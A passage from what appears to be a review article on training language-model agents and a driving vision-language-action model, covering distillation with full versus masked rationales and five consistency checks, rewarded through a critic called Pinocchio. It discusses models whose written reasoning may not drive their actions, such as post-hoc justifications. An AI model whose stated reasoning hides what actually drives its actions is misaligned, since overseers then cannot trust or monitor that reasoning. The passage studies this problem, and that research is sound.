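The students were Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, distilled by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with text from eight other models. Ouajdi and colleagues compared two losses. "Full" training covers the rationale, the calls and the answer, while "masked" training leaves out the rationale. Both leave out the observations, as is usual for agents. All the models in the table could reason before acting when tested.

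| Student | Tasks answered | Tool calls per task | Overlap with reference tools | Reference numbers matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 41.0% | 6.4 | 0.53 | 5.5% |
| 4B, masked | 59.5% | 5.3 | 0.57 | 9.8% |
| 4B, full | 35.0% | 5.0 | 0.54 | 5.9% |
| 9B, before training | 53.5% | 5.5 | 0.53 | 5.9% |
| 9B, masked | 86.0% | 4.0 | 0.57 | 8.3% |
| 9B, full | 17.5% | 6.7 | 0.52 | 6.4% |

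The overlap score is 1 if the student uses exactly the tools in the reference trace. Masked training raised this score slightly for both students and made them finish far more tasks. Full training made both finish fewer tasks than before. The 9B student may often have run out of turns, since each test ended after eight and it averaged 6.7 calls. But the 4B student made fewer calls and still seldom answered, so there must be a cause besides the turn limit.

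Full training seems to have hurt the student's ability to finish tasks more than the quality of its answers. Assuming unanswered tasks were scored as zero, the fully trained 9B student matched about 36% of the reference numbers on the tasks it answered, compared with about 10% for the masked student. But the fully trained student answered only 35 of the 200 tasks, and those may have been the easy ones.

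Ouajdi and colleagues suggest that the rationales made poor training text because they justify calls after the fact. This would fit Lee and colleagues' finding that reasoning written towards a known answer was harmful. Testing the explanation would require training another student on thoughts that a teacher wrote before choosing each call.

None of these scores measures the students' thoughts. A student could match every reference call while writing thoughts unrelated to those calls. Masked training makes this more plausible because it changes the calls without directly training the thoughts. Swapping the student's thoughts between tasks, as Mouseli and Moayedi did between histories, would show whether its calls still depend on them.

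### Consistency checks for driving models

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, do score the reasoning. Their model looks at a camera image, writes its reasoning, and plans a car's path for the next six seconds as 24 points. It was first distilled from Gemini, which wrote reasoning for recorded drives while looking at the path the car had taken and a chart of its speed. Gemini was told to mention neither in its justification. The student therefore learned from explanations written with hindsight, much like the thoughts Claude wrote for PC Agent-E.

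Each trace contains a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre, such as "yield, lane keeping". In a faithful model, according to Foutter and colleagues, each part depends only on the one before:

p(trace, path | image) = p(scene | image) · p(justification | scene) · p(manoeuvre | justification) · p(path | manoeuvre).

If this holds, changing the manoeuvre from "lane keeping" to "turn right" must produce a right turn. The researchers consider such edits impractical to train on, so they use five checks:

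1. The scene description fits the image.
2. The justification fits the scene description.
3. The manoeuvre fits the justification.
4. The path fits the manoeuvre.
5. The path fits the justification.

They point out that passing all five doesn't prove faithfulness. A model could choose its path directly from the image and write a matching explanation that doesn't affect the choice.

Their claim that a faithful model must pass these checks is also weaker than it looks, because their proof assumes that each part follows sensibly from the one before. A model that wrongly describes a green light as red, and brakes because of that description, fails the first check even though its trace led to the action. The second check also has a practical problem, because the Gemini judge that supplied the labels was told to ignore the scene description and assess whether the justification fits the image.

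Foutter and colleagues trained a small critic called Pinocchio on Gemini's verdicts, then used it in reinforcement learning with the reward

r = −(path error) + Σ log c + r(format),

where c is the critic's probability that a check passes, and the last term rewards correct layout. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the middle term is −0.53. If one drops to 0.1, it becomes −2.72, so a single bad link is expensive.

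The table gives results for drives in Germany, after training on drives in the United States. The path error is roughly in metres.

| Training | Path error | Manoeuvre fits justification | Path fits manoeuvre | All five checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 6.12 | 95.1% | 60.1% | 27.7% |
| Then rewarded for path accuracy | 4.17 | 95.5% | 73.6% | 43.4% |
| Then rewarded for matching reference reasoning | 4.28 | 97.4% | 78.3% | 57.5% |
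| Then rewarded with Pinocchio | 4.32 | 97.3% | 82.5% | 61.4% |

In poker the agents nearly always carried out their stated decision, but here the fine-tuned student's path matched its stated manoeuvre only 60% of the time. Some of these mismatches are probably failures of skill, since turning "yield" into 24 coordinates is much harder than repeating the word "call", and rewarding path accuracy alone raised the match rate to 74%.

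Pinocchio made the traces more consistent but slightly reduced accuracy. Gemini both supplied the critic's training labels and judged the final results, so some of the gain in consistency may reflect Gemini's biases. Its judgments matched those of the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check.

The researchers also edited hazards, such as a fallen cyclist, into 66 road scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model responded properly in both its reasoning and its path in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo, an open driving model from Nvidia. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only two scenes. The researchers changed only the images and let the model write its own reasoning, so a model that planned its path without using that reasoning could still have passed.
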